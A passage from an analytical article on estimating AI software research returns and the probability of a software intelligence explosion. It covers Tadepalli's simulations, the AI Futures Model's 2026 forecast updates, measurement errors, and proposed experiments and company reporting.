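| OpenAI's computing power and staff | 0.96 | 0.32 |

Even the top of the range for the paper-based estimate, 3.21, falls to 1.07.

Leaving computing power out of the calculation puts the result above one again, since dividing the efficiency growth of 1.1 by the staff growth of 0.85 gives 1.29. But this attributes all the progress to the staff, including any that came from giving them more computing power. The same three growth rates can therefore produce an r of 1.29 or returns of 0.32, depending on how much of the progress would have happened without the extra computing power.

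Tadepalli's central estimate also divides by staff growth alone, because the model behind it leaves out experiments. Dividing instead by Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15 would lower the estimate from 1.07 to 0.80.

The numerator is just as uncertain. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI guesses that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain, correcting that gain from threefold to tenfold only about doubles r, from 0.96 to 2.0 with OpenAI's inputs, whereas Epoch AI expects the correction to raise estimates of r several times over. A twofold gain would give 0.6 and a 50-fold gain 3.4. With computing power for experiments held fixed, the tenfold figure gives returns of about 0.66, again below one.

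A tenfold rate may also be recent. If software progress has sped up in the last few years, its growth hasn't been steady, and dividing the growth rates could mislead, as it did for chess.

### Research and progress missing from the data

Some of the known errors make r look too low. One is failing to count research borrowed from other fields. Modern language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a neural network, and the idea owes much to work in computer vision. A count of language-model papers leaves that work out, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out everyone outside the company.

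Chan and colleagues point out that research left out of the count affects r only if it grew at a different rate from the research that was counted. It probably grew more slowly, because leading AI companies have expanded much faster than universities, and a new field tends to grow quickly because it starts small. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that rate as the denominator would raise Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 4.4.

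The best measure probably lies between one company's staff and the whole sector. Much of the work done elsewhere may be of little use to the leading companies, because a method that helps a small model may not help a very large one. But a fast-growing company may have to hire researchers who are less productive than its current ones. Its headcount would then grow faster than its effective research effort, which is another reason the true r could be higher.

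Measures of efficiency are also incomplete, because most cover mainly pretraining and miss much of the progress made in post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length. A single post-training improvement has often matched the gain from a fivefold to 30-fold increase in training computation. Ho and Whitfill's second estimate uses OpenAI's staff count, which includes people who work on post-training, so it includes their effort but leaves out most of their results.

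Nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast post-training improves efficiency, because companies publish little about how much computation it uses. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year, without explaining it. If post-training tripled efficiency each year on top of the threefold gain from pretraining, efficiency would improve ninefold a year and r would double, from 0.96 to 1.9.

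### Computing power mistaken for better software

Other errors make r look too high. Training runs grew enormously over the period that the estimates cover, and some software improvements are worth more in larger runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older network called the LSTM. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, described by Epoch AI, the switch cut training computation by a factor of 6.3 at a small scale and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times as large. A company could get the larger saving without inventing anything new, just by training a bigger model, but it couldn't keep training bigger models with a fixed supply of chips.

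Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose value grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves only about 2.6-fold over eleven years for everything else. Most of the gain came from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

The experiments used at most 10^18 computing operations, so the results for the largest models, at around 10^23, are extrapolations. The experiments also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain much of the recent progress, partly because models kept improving in a year when training computation grew little. If so, a fixed supply of chips would hold progress back less than the figure of 2.6 implies.

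But some of the gains from better data also come from computing power. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training computation. That is a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency if we count only the small model's training, but someone had to train the large model first.

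Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, because developers may tune their models to the tests. Epoch AI guesses that this effect is fairly small, since the models improve at other work too.

### Training efficiency in place of running efficiency

Most of the estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a system, not how efficiently they can run it. The reinforcement-learning estimate is even further from measuring running efficiency, because it measures how much practice a system needs to learn a game.

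Where researchers have measured both, training and running efficiency have improved at similar rates. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the running efficiency of image-recognition systems doubled about every 15 months and their training efficiency about every 16 months. For language models, Tadepalli reports growth rates of 1.17 a year for running efficiency and 0.99 for pretraining efficiency.

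These comparisons don't settle whether the estimates are too high or too low. The 1.17 comes from the prices of a small number of openly available models over about a year and a half, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training. By one estimate, using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training cuts the computation needed to run the model by about a factor of ten. Such savings would be harder to repeat if the supply of chips were fixed.

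Training efficiency may also matter more than its growth rate suggests, if a single, more capable AI researcher can do more than two copies of the old one. In that case, the estimates would understate r.

### Noise and disagreement about what to measure

More data would shrink some of these errors. A longer record would narrow the standard error for chess, and frequent measurements in other fields would replace the single average growth rates. More data would also help with estimates that depend on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with roughly a fifth of the training computation, which extrapolates to an implausible gain of more than 200-million-fold over a year.

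More data of the same kind wouldn't always help. In the US economy, research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly between 1948 and 2014 that Erdil and colleagues found 67 yearly observations provided only about as much information as three for separating λ from β. They couldn't rule out that this measure of research had no effect on productivity from those data alone.

Other errors come from disagreements about what belongs in the ratio. Even with perfect records of OpenAI's staff and computing power, anyone estimating returns would still have to decide whether to count university researchers, and whether a gain that appears only in larger training runs is a gain in software.

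Tadepalli's estimate combines both kinds of error. It pools four measures of efficiency, which give very different returns if each is divided by the same staff growth of 0.86:

| Measure of efficiency | Growth rate per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Running language models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Pretraining language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition systems | 0.92 | 1.07 |
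| Gains in training that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the first measure half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other three, which produces the pooled rate of 0.92. With equal weights for all four, the pooled rate would be 0.79 and r would be 0.92, below one.

The range of 0.45 to 2.52 doesn't reflect this disagreement, because Tadepalli sets the spread of the pooled rate by averaging the uncertainty within each source and adds nothing for the differences between sources. As a result, the lowest of the four measures lies almost six standard deviations below the centre of the pooled distribution. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, but researchers would first have to agree on which rate they mean.

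For language models, these choices change the estimate more than noise does. The range around the paper-based estimate runs from 1.07 to 3.21, a factor of three. Changing the measure of research input and holding computing power for experiments fixed lowers the central estimate from 1.89 to 0.32, a factor of six.

Forecasters can settle some of these choices by specifying what they are forecasting. If the supply of chips is fixed, gains that require larger training runs or more computing power for experiments shouldn't count, which favours the lower figures. Post-training and research done elsewhere should count, which favours the higher ones. Nobody has measured all of these for the same AI systems over the same years, and Ho and Whitfill think new experiments would now help more than further analysis of historical data.

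## What a forecast can claim when returns may be above or below one

A forecaster who has only the existing estimates of r can give either a single best value or a probability that r is above one. A single value leads to an all-or-nothing prediction, because the standard model fizzles at r = 0.99 and blows up at r = 1.01. The probability changes gradually as the estimate of r rises. Given the uncertainty in one recent estimate, moving its central value from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the chance of a blow-up from 49% to 51%.

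### From an interval to a probability

That estimate is Tadepalli's figure for efficiency returns, which has a median of 1.07 and a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The top of the interval is about 2.4 times the median, and the bottom is the median divided by about 2.4. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of r follows a bell curve, has this shape. The standard deviation of the bell curve is

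s = ln(2.52 / 0.45) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.44

On a log scale, the median is about 0.068 and the threshold is zero. The median is therefore only 0.15 standard deviations above the threshold, and 56% of the distribution lies above one.

The next table shows how this probability changes if the median is 20% lower or higher. The last column repeats the calculation with a third of the spread in the logarithm of r, which would narrow the interval around 1.07 to between 0.80 and 1.43.

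| Median r | Chance that r exceeds one, present spread | Chance that r exceeds one, a third of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 36% | 14% |
| 1.07 | 56% | 68% |
| 1.28 | 72% | 96% |

A 20% error in the median changes the forecast by 15 to 20 percentage points with the present spread, and can change it by more than 50 with the narrower spread. More precise measurements would make the forecast more confident, but also more sensitive to an error common to all of them. For example, Tadepalli's median falls to 0.80 if the denominator is Ho and Whitfill's measure of research input instead of staff growth. The chance that r exceeds one then drops from 56% to 31% with the present spread, and from 68% to 6% with the narrower one.

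The same calculation gives very different results for other published estimates. The next table assumes log-normal distributions, except for chess, where it assumes a normal distribution.

| Estimate | Central r | Chance that r exceeds one |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 13% |
| AI models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 56% |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 76% |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 97% |

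A forecaster who trusts all four equally gets 61%. One who gives chess half the weight and splits the rest equally gets 45%.

If a fixed supply of computing power for experiments raises the threshold to 3, the chance based on the language-model estimate falls from 97% to 8%. Someone who thought this bottleneck equally likely to apply in full or not at all would put the chance at about 53%. Tadepalli's 56% is similar, but it is near a half because the estimate is noisy, whereas the 53% is an average of two confident and very different forecasts. More data on past growth rates would do little to change the 53%, because the main uncertainty is whether the experiment bottleneck applies.

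Forecasts are calibrated if, in the long run, events given a 56% probability happen 56% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Nobody can directly check the calibration of a 56% forecast of a software intelligence explosion, because the first one can happen only once. Even if the forecast were calibrated, it wouldn't be very informative. A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.250, while calibrated forecasts score 0.246 on average at 56% and 0.029 at 97%.

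### How precise an estimate would have to be

Suppose r really is 1.07 and a new study arrives at exactly that figure. To be 90% confident that r is above one, the researchers need the estimate to be 1.28 standard errors above the threshold, so the standard error of the logarithm can be at most

0.068 / 1.28 ≈ 0.053

That corresponds to a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.19, or roughly 10% either way, which is about one-eighth as wide as Tadepalli's interval. Narrowing the interval that much would take about 70 times as much data if all the error were independent noise, but much of the error isn't noise.

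Even that precision might not be enough, because half the time a real study's estimate would be lower than 1.07, and the researchers would be less than 90% confident. To reach 90% confidence in nine studies out of ten, they would need a standard error of about 2.6%.

Telling whether r is above or below one is much easier when r is further from one. If r is 1.5, an estimate with a 95% interval of a factor of 1.9 either way gives 90% confidence that r is above one. The precision researchers need therefore depends on r, the value they are trying to find.

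The same uncertainty affects anyone who wants to keep r below one. Tadepalli calculates that a regulator could rule out an explosion in the model by lowering median efficiency returns by about 6%, from 1.07 to one. But with the present spread around the median, a cut of that size leaves a 50% chance that returns are still above one. To be 90% sure that returns are below one, the regulator would have to lower the median by about 47%, to 0.57.

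### Probabilities of dates

A probability that r exceeds one also groups very different outcomes together. About 18% of Tadepalli's distribution lies between 0.9 and 1.1, where it may take years to tell a fizzle from an explosion. The probability of a given acceleration by a given date is more useful for planning.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, λ is 1, r stays constant and there is no ceiling. Each doubling then takes q = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, and if r is above one, growth becomes ten times as fast as at the start after

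0.9 × 4.5 / (1 − q) months

Applying this to the same distribution of r gives:

| Growth becomes ten times as fast within | Lowest r that achieves this | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.46 | 3% |
| 2 years | 1.36 | 29% |
| 5 years | 1.11 | 46% |
| any length of time | just above 1 | 56% |

About half of the draws that eventually accelerate tenfold do so within two years. The two-year forecast depends less on whether r is 0.99 or 1.01 than on whether it is 1.2 or 1.5.

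Averages summarise such a forecast poorly. Two years after the start, the draw with the median value of r has improved software about 62-fold. A quarter of draws have improved it less than 16-fold, and about 26% have already blown up. The average improvement is therefore infinite, as it would be even if only one draw in a million had blown up. A ceiling of a billion-fold improvement makes the two-year average finite, but that average is still more than 250 million-fold and mostly reflects the forecaster's guess about the ceiling. The average blow-up date doesn't help either, because 44% of draws never blow up.

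Reporting the median draw avoids infinities but hides whether growth is likely to slow or accelerate. At the median, r = 1.07, each doubling takes about 4% less time than the last, which looks like mild acceleration. But half of the distribution lies outside the range from 0.80 to 1.44. At r = 0.80, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and software improves about 150-fold in five years. At r = 1.44, each doubling takes 19% less time, and the blow-up comes just before the end of the second year. Forecasters can show this difference by giving the probability of each kind of future and describing a typical path for each.

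A similar formula in climate science puts the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at roughly 1.2 °C / (1 − f), where f measures how strongly feedbacks, such as extra water vapour, amplify the initial warming. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker's *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007) showed that symmetric uncertainty about f produces lopsided uncertainty about warming. An f of 0.65 gives 3.4 °C. Lowering f by 0.13 reduces the warming by 0.9 °C, but raising it by the same amount adds 2 °C. Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to rule out very high warming. Ilya Zaliapin and Michael Ghil's *Another look at climate sensitivity* (2010) replied that the formula keeps only the linear part of the climate's response. With nonlinear terms included, warming stays finite even at f = 1, so the long tail isn't inevitable. The blow-up date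 for software, 1/(ε g₀), depends on ε in much the same way as warming depends on 1 − f, and ceilings and delays prevent the blow-up much as the nonlinear terms keep warming finite. However, climate scientists generally expect f to be below one, whereas r could be above or below one.

### An explosion in 49% of simulations

Tadepalli's model also requires AI to take over human research tasks fast enough, so a probability for efficiency returns alone isn't sufficient. Tadepalli combined the two conditions by drawing six uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times.

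Four of the inputs serve mainly to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. The first is the growth rate of METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The second is the share of that growth due to better software, which Tadepalli puts at 46%, with the rest due to more computing power. The third is how research work divides between short and long tasks, and the fourth is σ, which measures how well tasks substitute for one another.

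At the central estimates, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. But the estimate of how the work is distributed comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the figure to about 30%.

Efficiency returns exceeded one in 56% of the simulations and capability returns in 85%. Tadepalli counts a simulation as an explosion when both exceed one, which happened in 49%. In another 37%, only capability returns exceeded one, so slow efficiency gains prevented an explosion. Only efficiency returns exceeded one in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%.

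Both central estimates are above one, the lower being 1.07, which points to an explosion. But the smaller of the two returns has a median of 0.99 across the simulations, which points to a fizzle. Given the quality of the data, Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 1.07 and 0.99, but a forecaster who reported only the type of growth would have to choose between opposite answers.

To find which inputs matter most, Tadepalli also calculated how much the variance of the outcome would shrink, on average, if researchers learned one input exactly. The outcome is 1 if a simulation produces an explosion and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variance. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the remaining 31% depends on how efficiency progress combines with them. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced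 an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

In this model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the variance. The remaining variance is about the same as that of a forecast of 84% or 16%, so researchers would typically still have about a one-in-six chance of being wrong about the outcome.

The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, most of which comes from past AI development. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The choice of ranges noticeably affects the results. Capability returns are 3.45 at the central estimates, but their median in the simulations is 2.01, largely because some of the ranges extend much further below the central estimate than above it. The range for σ, for example, runs from 0 to 0.83 around a central value of 0.61.

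To turn the 49% into a probability, a forecaster also has to judge how far to trust the model. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it captures the main forces, and would put the chance of an explosion at 20% if it doesn't, perhaps because computing power for experiments is scarce. The combined probability is 0.6 × 49% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 37%. The 60% and the 20% are both judgements, and they affect the answer as much as anything in the simulations.

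### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this kind of judgement explicit. Its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, simulates AI progress from the present to superintelligence, and the group then adjusts the results by hand.

Unlike the standard model, the AI Futures Model lets computing power keep growing and gives a central role to research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI can write all the code a company needs, more code helps less and less because the company can't run enough experiments to use it, while better taste gets more out of each experiment.

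The model's condition for acceleration resembles r > 1. Software efficiency, A, follows the usual law of motion with λ equal to 1. The parameter m is the number of times research taste doubles when effective computing power doubles, where effective computing power counts better software as well as more chips. If only taste improves, while chips and coding stay fixed, research effort grows in proportion to A^m. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(m−β), so better taste alone makes progress accelerate if

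m > β

The ratio m/β plays the same role as r. Each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last.

With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, m exceeded β in 38% of runs. In the median run, m was about a fifth below β, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. But in 17% of runs, each doubling took less than about 70% as long as the last. Looking only at the median run would therefore miss a substantial chance of rapid acceleration.

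Progress can also be fast when m is below β, because the number of chips keeps growing and AI keeps getting better at coding. With Lifland's inputs, 43% of runs went from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. Since m exceeded β in only 38% of runs, at least 5% of all runs were that fast with m at or below β. Half of all runs took about five years or less.

Lifland then raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of automated coding from 43% to 60%, and within one year from 26% to 30%, mainly because AI would also speed up chip-making and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. But Lifland moved the median date for fully automated coding later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. In August 2026 a co-author, Brendan Halstead, required a quarter of runs to have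 at least six months between automated coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, to allow for unforeseen steps that nobody can speed up.

These adjustments are large compared with the differences between many published estimates of r, and they are hard to check. But leaving the model's output unadjusted would mean assuming that chip-making never speeds up and that the authors have made no mistakes.

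The group's earlier model, from April 2025, implied returns of 2.77 and 1.56 at different stages, both well above one. Eight months later, the median run of the new model was below one. The group attributes most of this change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, which it had based on how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability on other tasks. The point forecast changed from an explosion to a fizzle before anyone had observed fully automated AI research.

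### How the forecasts fared in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the model's release. The group considers coding fully automated when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change and said they were somewhat more confident. They had added two ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

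Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

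They responded by keeping only the runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for an AI researcher good enough to replace all human researchers was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth since then. After considering several simpler methods too, they all expected such a system to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

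About one in 25 of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove that a model is wrong. It does favour any rival model that gave the event a higher chance. If another model had given the speed-up a 20% chance, the observation would favour that model by at least five to one. But METR would not have been surprised by a true overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the August forecasts look much less mistaken if the rate was near the bottom of that range.

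Discarding the runs that don't match also can't fix a model with the wrong structure, because the remaining runs all share that structure. Lifland and colleagues considered changing the model as well as its inputs, but reached no strong conclusion about why it had been wrong.

The surprise was about how fast AI and people were making progress together while the supply of chips was growing. It is good evidence that full automation could come sooner and that progress could already be fast when it arrives. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating after that if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

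Other forecasters had also expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI development. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to give fast progress more weight in future forecasts of what AI can do, but they don't show how to correct estimates of r, because the progress over those 18 months didn't come from fully automated research on a fixed supply of chips.

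### The argument over false precision

Critics of these models, including some readers of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, object that equations and simulations make guesses look more precise than they are. A similar objection to the AI Futures Model is that it has so many parameters that readers have to trust whoever chose the values. One critic doubted any forecast that used METR's time horizon to predict how much AI would speed up research, because the relation between the two is so unclear.

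The history of the AI Futures Model offers some support for the critics. Its authors found that their April 2025 model had failed to take proper account of diminishing returns to software research. It had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. They corrected this, estimated smaller speed-ups from early AI systems and made other changes, which together delayed the median date for superhuman coding by about three to five years. They said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. Running the old model more times could not have revealed the mistaken assumption about returns, because every run used it.

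The modellers reply that intuition has the same weaknesses, and that they are harder to see. A person who expects an explosion, or dismisses one, is also making assumptions about diminishing returns, but other people can't inspect or correct them. The AI Futures Model's developers say that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are guesses, which readers can change on its website. Kokotajlo considers it the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't much trust its date for automation, and he trusts its estimate of the speed of progress after that even less.

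This reply is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't justify taking the exact percentages seriously. If a plausible 20% error in the median of r can move the probability from 36% to 72%, the difference between 49% and 56% carries almost no information. A forecaster could reasonably say that an explosion is about as likely as not, or give the whole range and list the assumptions that would lead to a probability near either end.

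Policymakers may not need a more precise forecast. Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold speed-up within about 1.5 years from central estimates of r, although two of the three 90% intervals around those estimates include one, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. But their case for preparation requires only that an explosion be a serious possibility. They argue that progress during an explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking and that some legal and institutional safeguards take years to establish, so governments should prepare measures in advance and put them into effect as evidence emerges.

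Suppose a measure would prevent a given loss if an explosion happened and would achieve nothing otherwise. It is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of an explosion multiplied by that loss. If the probability is between 36% and 72%, a measure that costs 5% of the loss is worth taking, and one that costs 90% isn't. The exact probability within that range affects the decision only for measures that cost between 36% and 72% of the loss.

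Emergency plans and requirements for companies to report on their automated research probably impose little burden by this standard. Halting the development of advanced AI would be far more burdensome, so that decision could depend on the forecast. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, partly because they now expected AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027. They also argued that companies were not on track to align such a system, which would be dangerous even if r were below one. Chan and colleagues instead ask governments to prepare ways of pausing particular AI research work in data centres and of verifying international agreements to slow progress. Preparing these tools would be much less burdensome than a pause and would let governments wait for better evidence before deciding whether to use them.

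## Which measurements could show the side of the threshold

Governments can wait for better evidence only if it will arrive in time. When returns are close to one, it is hard to tell which side of the threshold they are on by checking whether each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. The doubling time changes slowly in that range, and extra chips or further automation can change it just as much.

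### How many doublings it takes to tell

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, with λ = 1 and r = 1.1. Each doubling then takes about 6% less time than the last. The sixth doubling takes 27% less time than the first, so if the first took 8 months, the sixth would take 5.8. That drop is small compared with the interval of 5 to 14 months around Epoch AI's estimate for training efficiency.

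A long run of doublings is easier to judge because the change in their length accumulates. Suppose someone measures the length of each doubling with a standard error of 30%, roughly the precision of the Epoch AI estimate, and fits a steady trend to the results. The next table shows how long the measurements must continue to give 90% confidence about whether r is above or below one. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that the errors are independent and that the fitted trend happens to match the true one exactly.

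| Returns (r) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Sixth doubling, compared with the first | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.4 times as long | 3 | 19 months |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 47% longer | 7 | 40 months |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 27% shorter | 8 | 29 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 69% shorter | 4 | 13 months |

At r = 1.5, confirmation would come after 13 months, and the blow-up would follow at 22 months. At r = 1.01, confirmation would take more than thirty doublings and more than ten years. These times are optimistic, because the Epoch AI estimate averages over about eleven years of progress and a single doubling provides much less data. Ord expects the same difficulty with any measure of AI progress, because small differences in the feedback near the threshold have large effects later and the available measurements are rough.

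### Acceleration from more chips or more automation

The table also assumes a fixed number of chips and fully automated research, but every company still adds chips and relies on people for part of the research. Both can shorten doubling times even when r is below one.

According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which cites Epoch AI, the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Suppose AI did all the research, r were 0.7, and the chips available for research also doubled every seven months. If software initially improved at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, the first doubling would take 4.2 months and the sixth 3.2, or 24% less. The doubling time would shorten by almost the same percentage at r = 1.1 with fixed chips. The two cases would differ clearly only later, when the doubling time would settle at three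 months at r = 0.7 but keep falling at r = 1.1.

An observer who knows how fast the chip supply grew can try to subtract its effect, using the relation

change in log growth rate = λ × (change in log chips) + ε × (change in log efficiency)

In the example, the number of chips rises 8.4-fold over the six doublings and the growth rate rises by 42%. An observer who knows that λ is 1 calculates the true r of 0.7. An observer who uses the same start and end points but assumes a λ of 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's median, calculates an r of 0.81. Assuming a λ of 0.15, the bottom of their range, gives an r of 1.05, which is above the threshold of 1.

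A rising automated share of research can mislead similarly. Suppose chips and staff stay fixed, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, so people can concentrate on the rest. With λ at 1 and r at 0.7, improvements become 2.7 times as hard to find with each doubling of efficiency. But if the share of tasks that only people can do falls from a half to a sixth during that doubling, the laboratory does three times as much research, and growth speeds up by 11%. This acceleration ends once AI does every task. Research labour then only doubles with each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last.

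Progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Nearly two years later, Claude was still leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's own measure.

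METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026 is about the same size. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave a ratio of 1.4. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the start of this acceleration in late 2025.

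### What a finite stretch of growth can show

Ord shows that returns over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude a blow-up without a strong assumption about the growth law, so even a perfect record over a thousandfold improvement would not be enough to predict one. Whether efficiency becomes infinite depends on the sum of all the doubling times, including those not yet observed. If r were 1.1 for the first ten doublings and 0.9 for all later ones, efficiency would never blow up. If r were instead 0.9 for the first ten and 1.1 for all later ones, efficiency would eventually blow up, even though each of the first ten doublings had taken longer than the one before.

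Rising growth rates are not proof either. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would outpace every exponential but never reach infinity.

Ord points out that the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Elo ratings in chess are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially in strength. METR's estimate for Anthropic is in index points, so it shows that software efficiency is accelerating only if a point represents the same percentage gain in efficiency at the top of the index as lower down, and only after allowing for the extra computing power used in training.

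Ord's argument is about the whole future path, so it weakens short forecasts much less. Forecasting whether progress will accelerate over the next two years requires only the returns over the range that software will cover in that time. Ord accepts measured returns above one as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below one as limited evidence against it. Ord would also look at how returns change as software improves and at how far companies can shorten the generation time.

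### Proposed experiments

Because growth records mix many influences, Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments that change one at a time. One is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. If companies give the most chips to their most promising projects, ordinary records can't separate the value of the computing power from the value of the ideas.

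Such an experiment could change the forecast. Suppose labour and computing power combine as a Cobb-Douglas product and λ is 1. A team with ten times the computing power should progress 4.6 times as fast if computing power's share in research, κ, is two thirds, but only 1.6 times as fast if κ is 0.2. If r is 1.39, the quantity that has to exceed one, (1 − κ)r, is 0.46 in the first case and 1.11 in the second. But the experiment would measure κ near today's mix of labour and computing power, and κ might be very different once full automation has multiplied labour, possibly thousands of times.

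Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones, which would help show how much a fixed supply of chips holds research back. But a test at the largest scale needs as much computing power as the largest training runs, and few organisations have that much.

Researchers could also separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, for example by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, in all four combinations. Ho and Whitfill say that an explosion might look less likely if data explained most of the progress. Chan and colleagues give one reason data could hold AI back. In mathematics and coding, AI systems can generate their own attempts and check them quickly, but in fields such as biology they may have to wait for slow or expensive real-world results.

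One reader of the proposal doubted that these experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying what prevents AI from automating real research tasks, such as its limited ability to keep learning on the job. Ho and Whitfill themselves don't expect the experiments to settle the matter. None of the three experiments would measure r directly, because r also depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which can be observed only as software improves.

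### What companies could report

Companies already have much of the information needed for better estimates of r. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to submit standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports could cover how fast algorithms become more efficient, how much of the research AI does, and how companies divide their research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. They note that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which indicators to report.

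How spending is divided among inputs would show how much weight each should get when calculating the growth of research effort. This matters more now that AI supplies some of the labour. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than its staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as long. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, research labour per member of staff would have more than doubled in about eleven weeks. If it were worth a tenth as much, the increase would have been at least 19%. An estimate that divided the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff alone would leave out this increase and overstate r.

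Inferring r from an acceleration requires knowing how much extra research produced it. Suppose efficiency has risen tenfold, its growth rate has doubled, and λ is 1. Research effort must then have outpaced the growing difficulty of finding improvements by a factor of two. The same acceleration implies very different returns depending on the growth of effort:

| Growth in research effort | Implied r |
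|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.43 |
| 20-fold | 1.00 |
| 30-fold | 0.85 |

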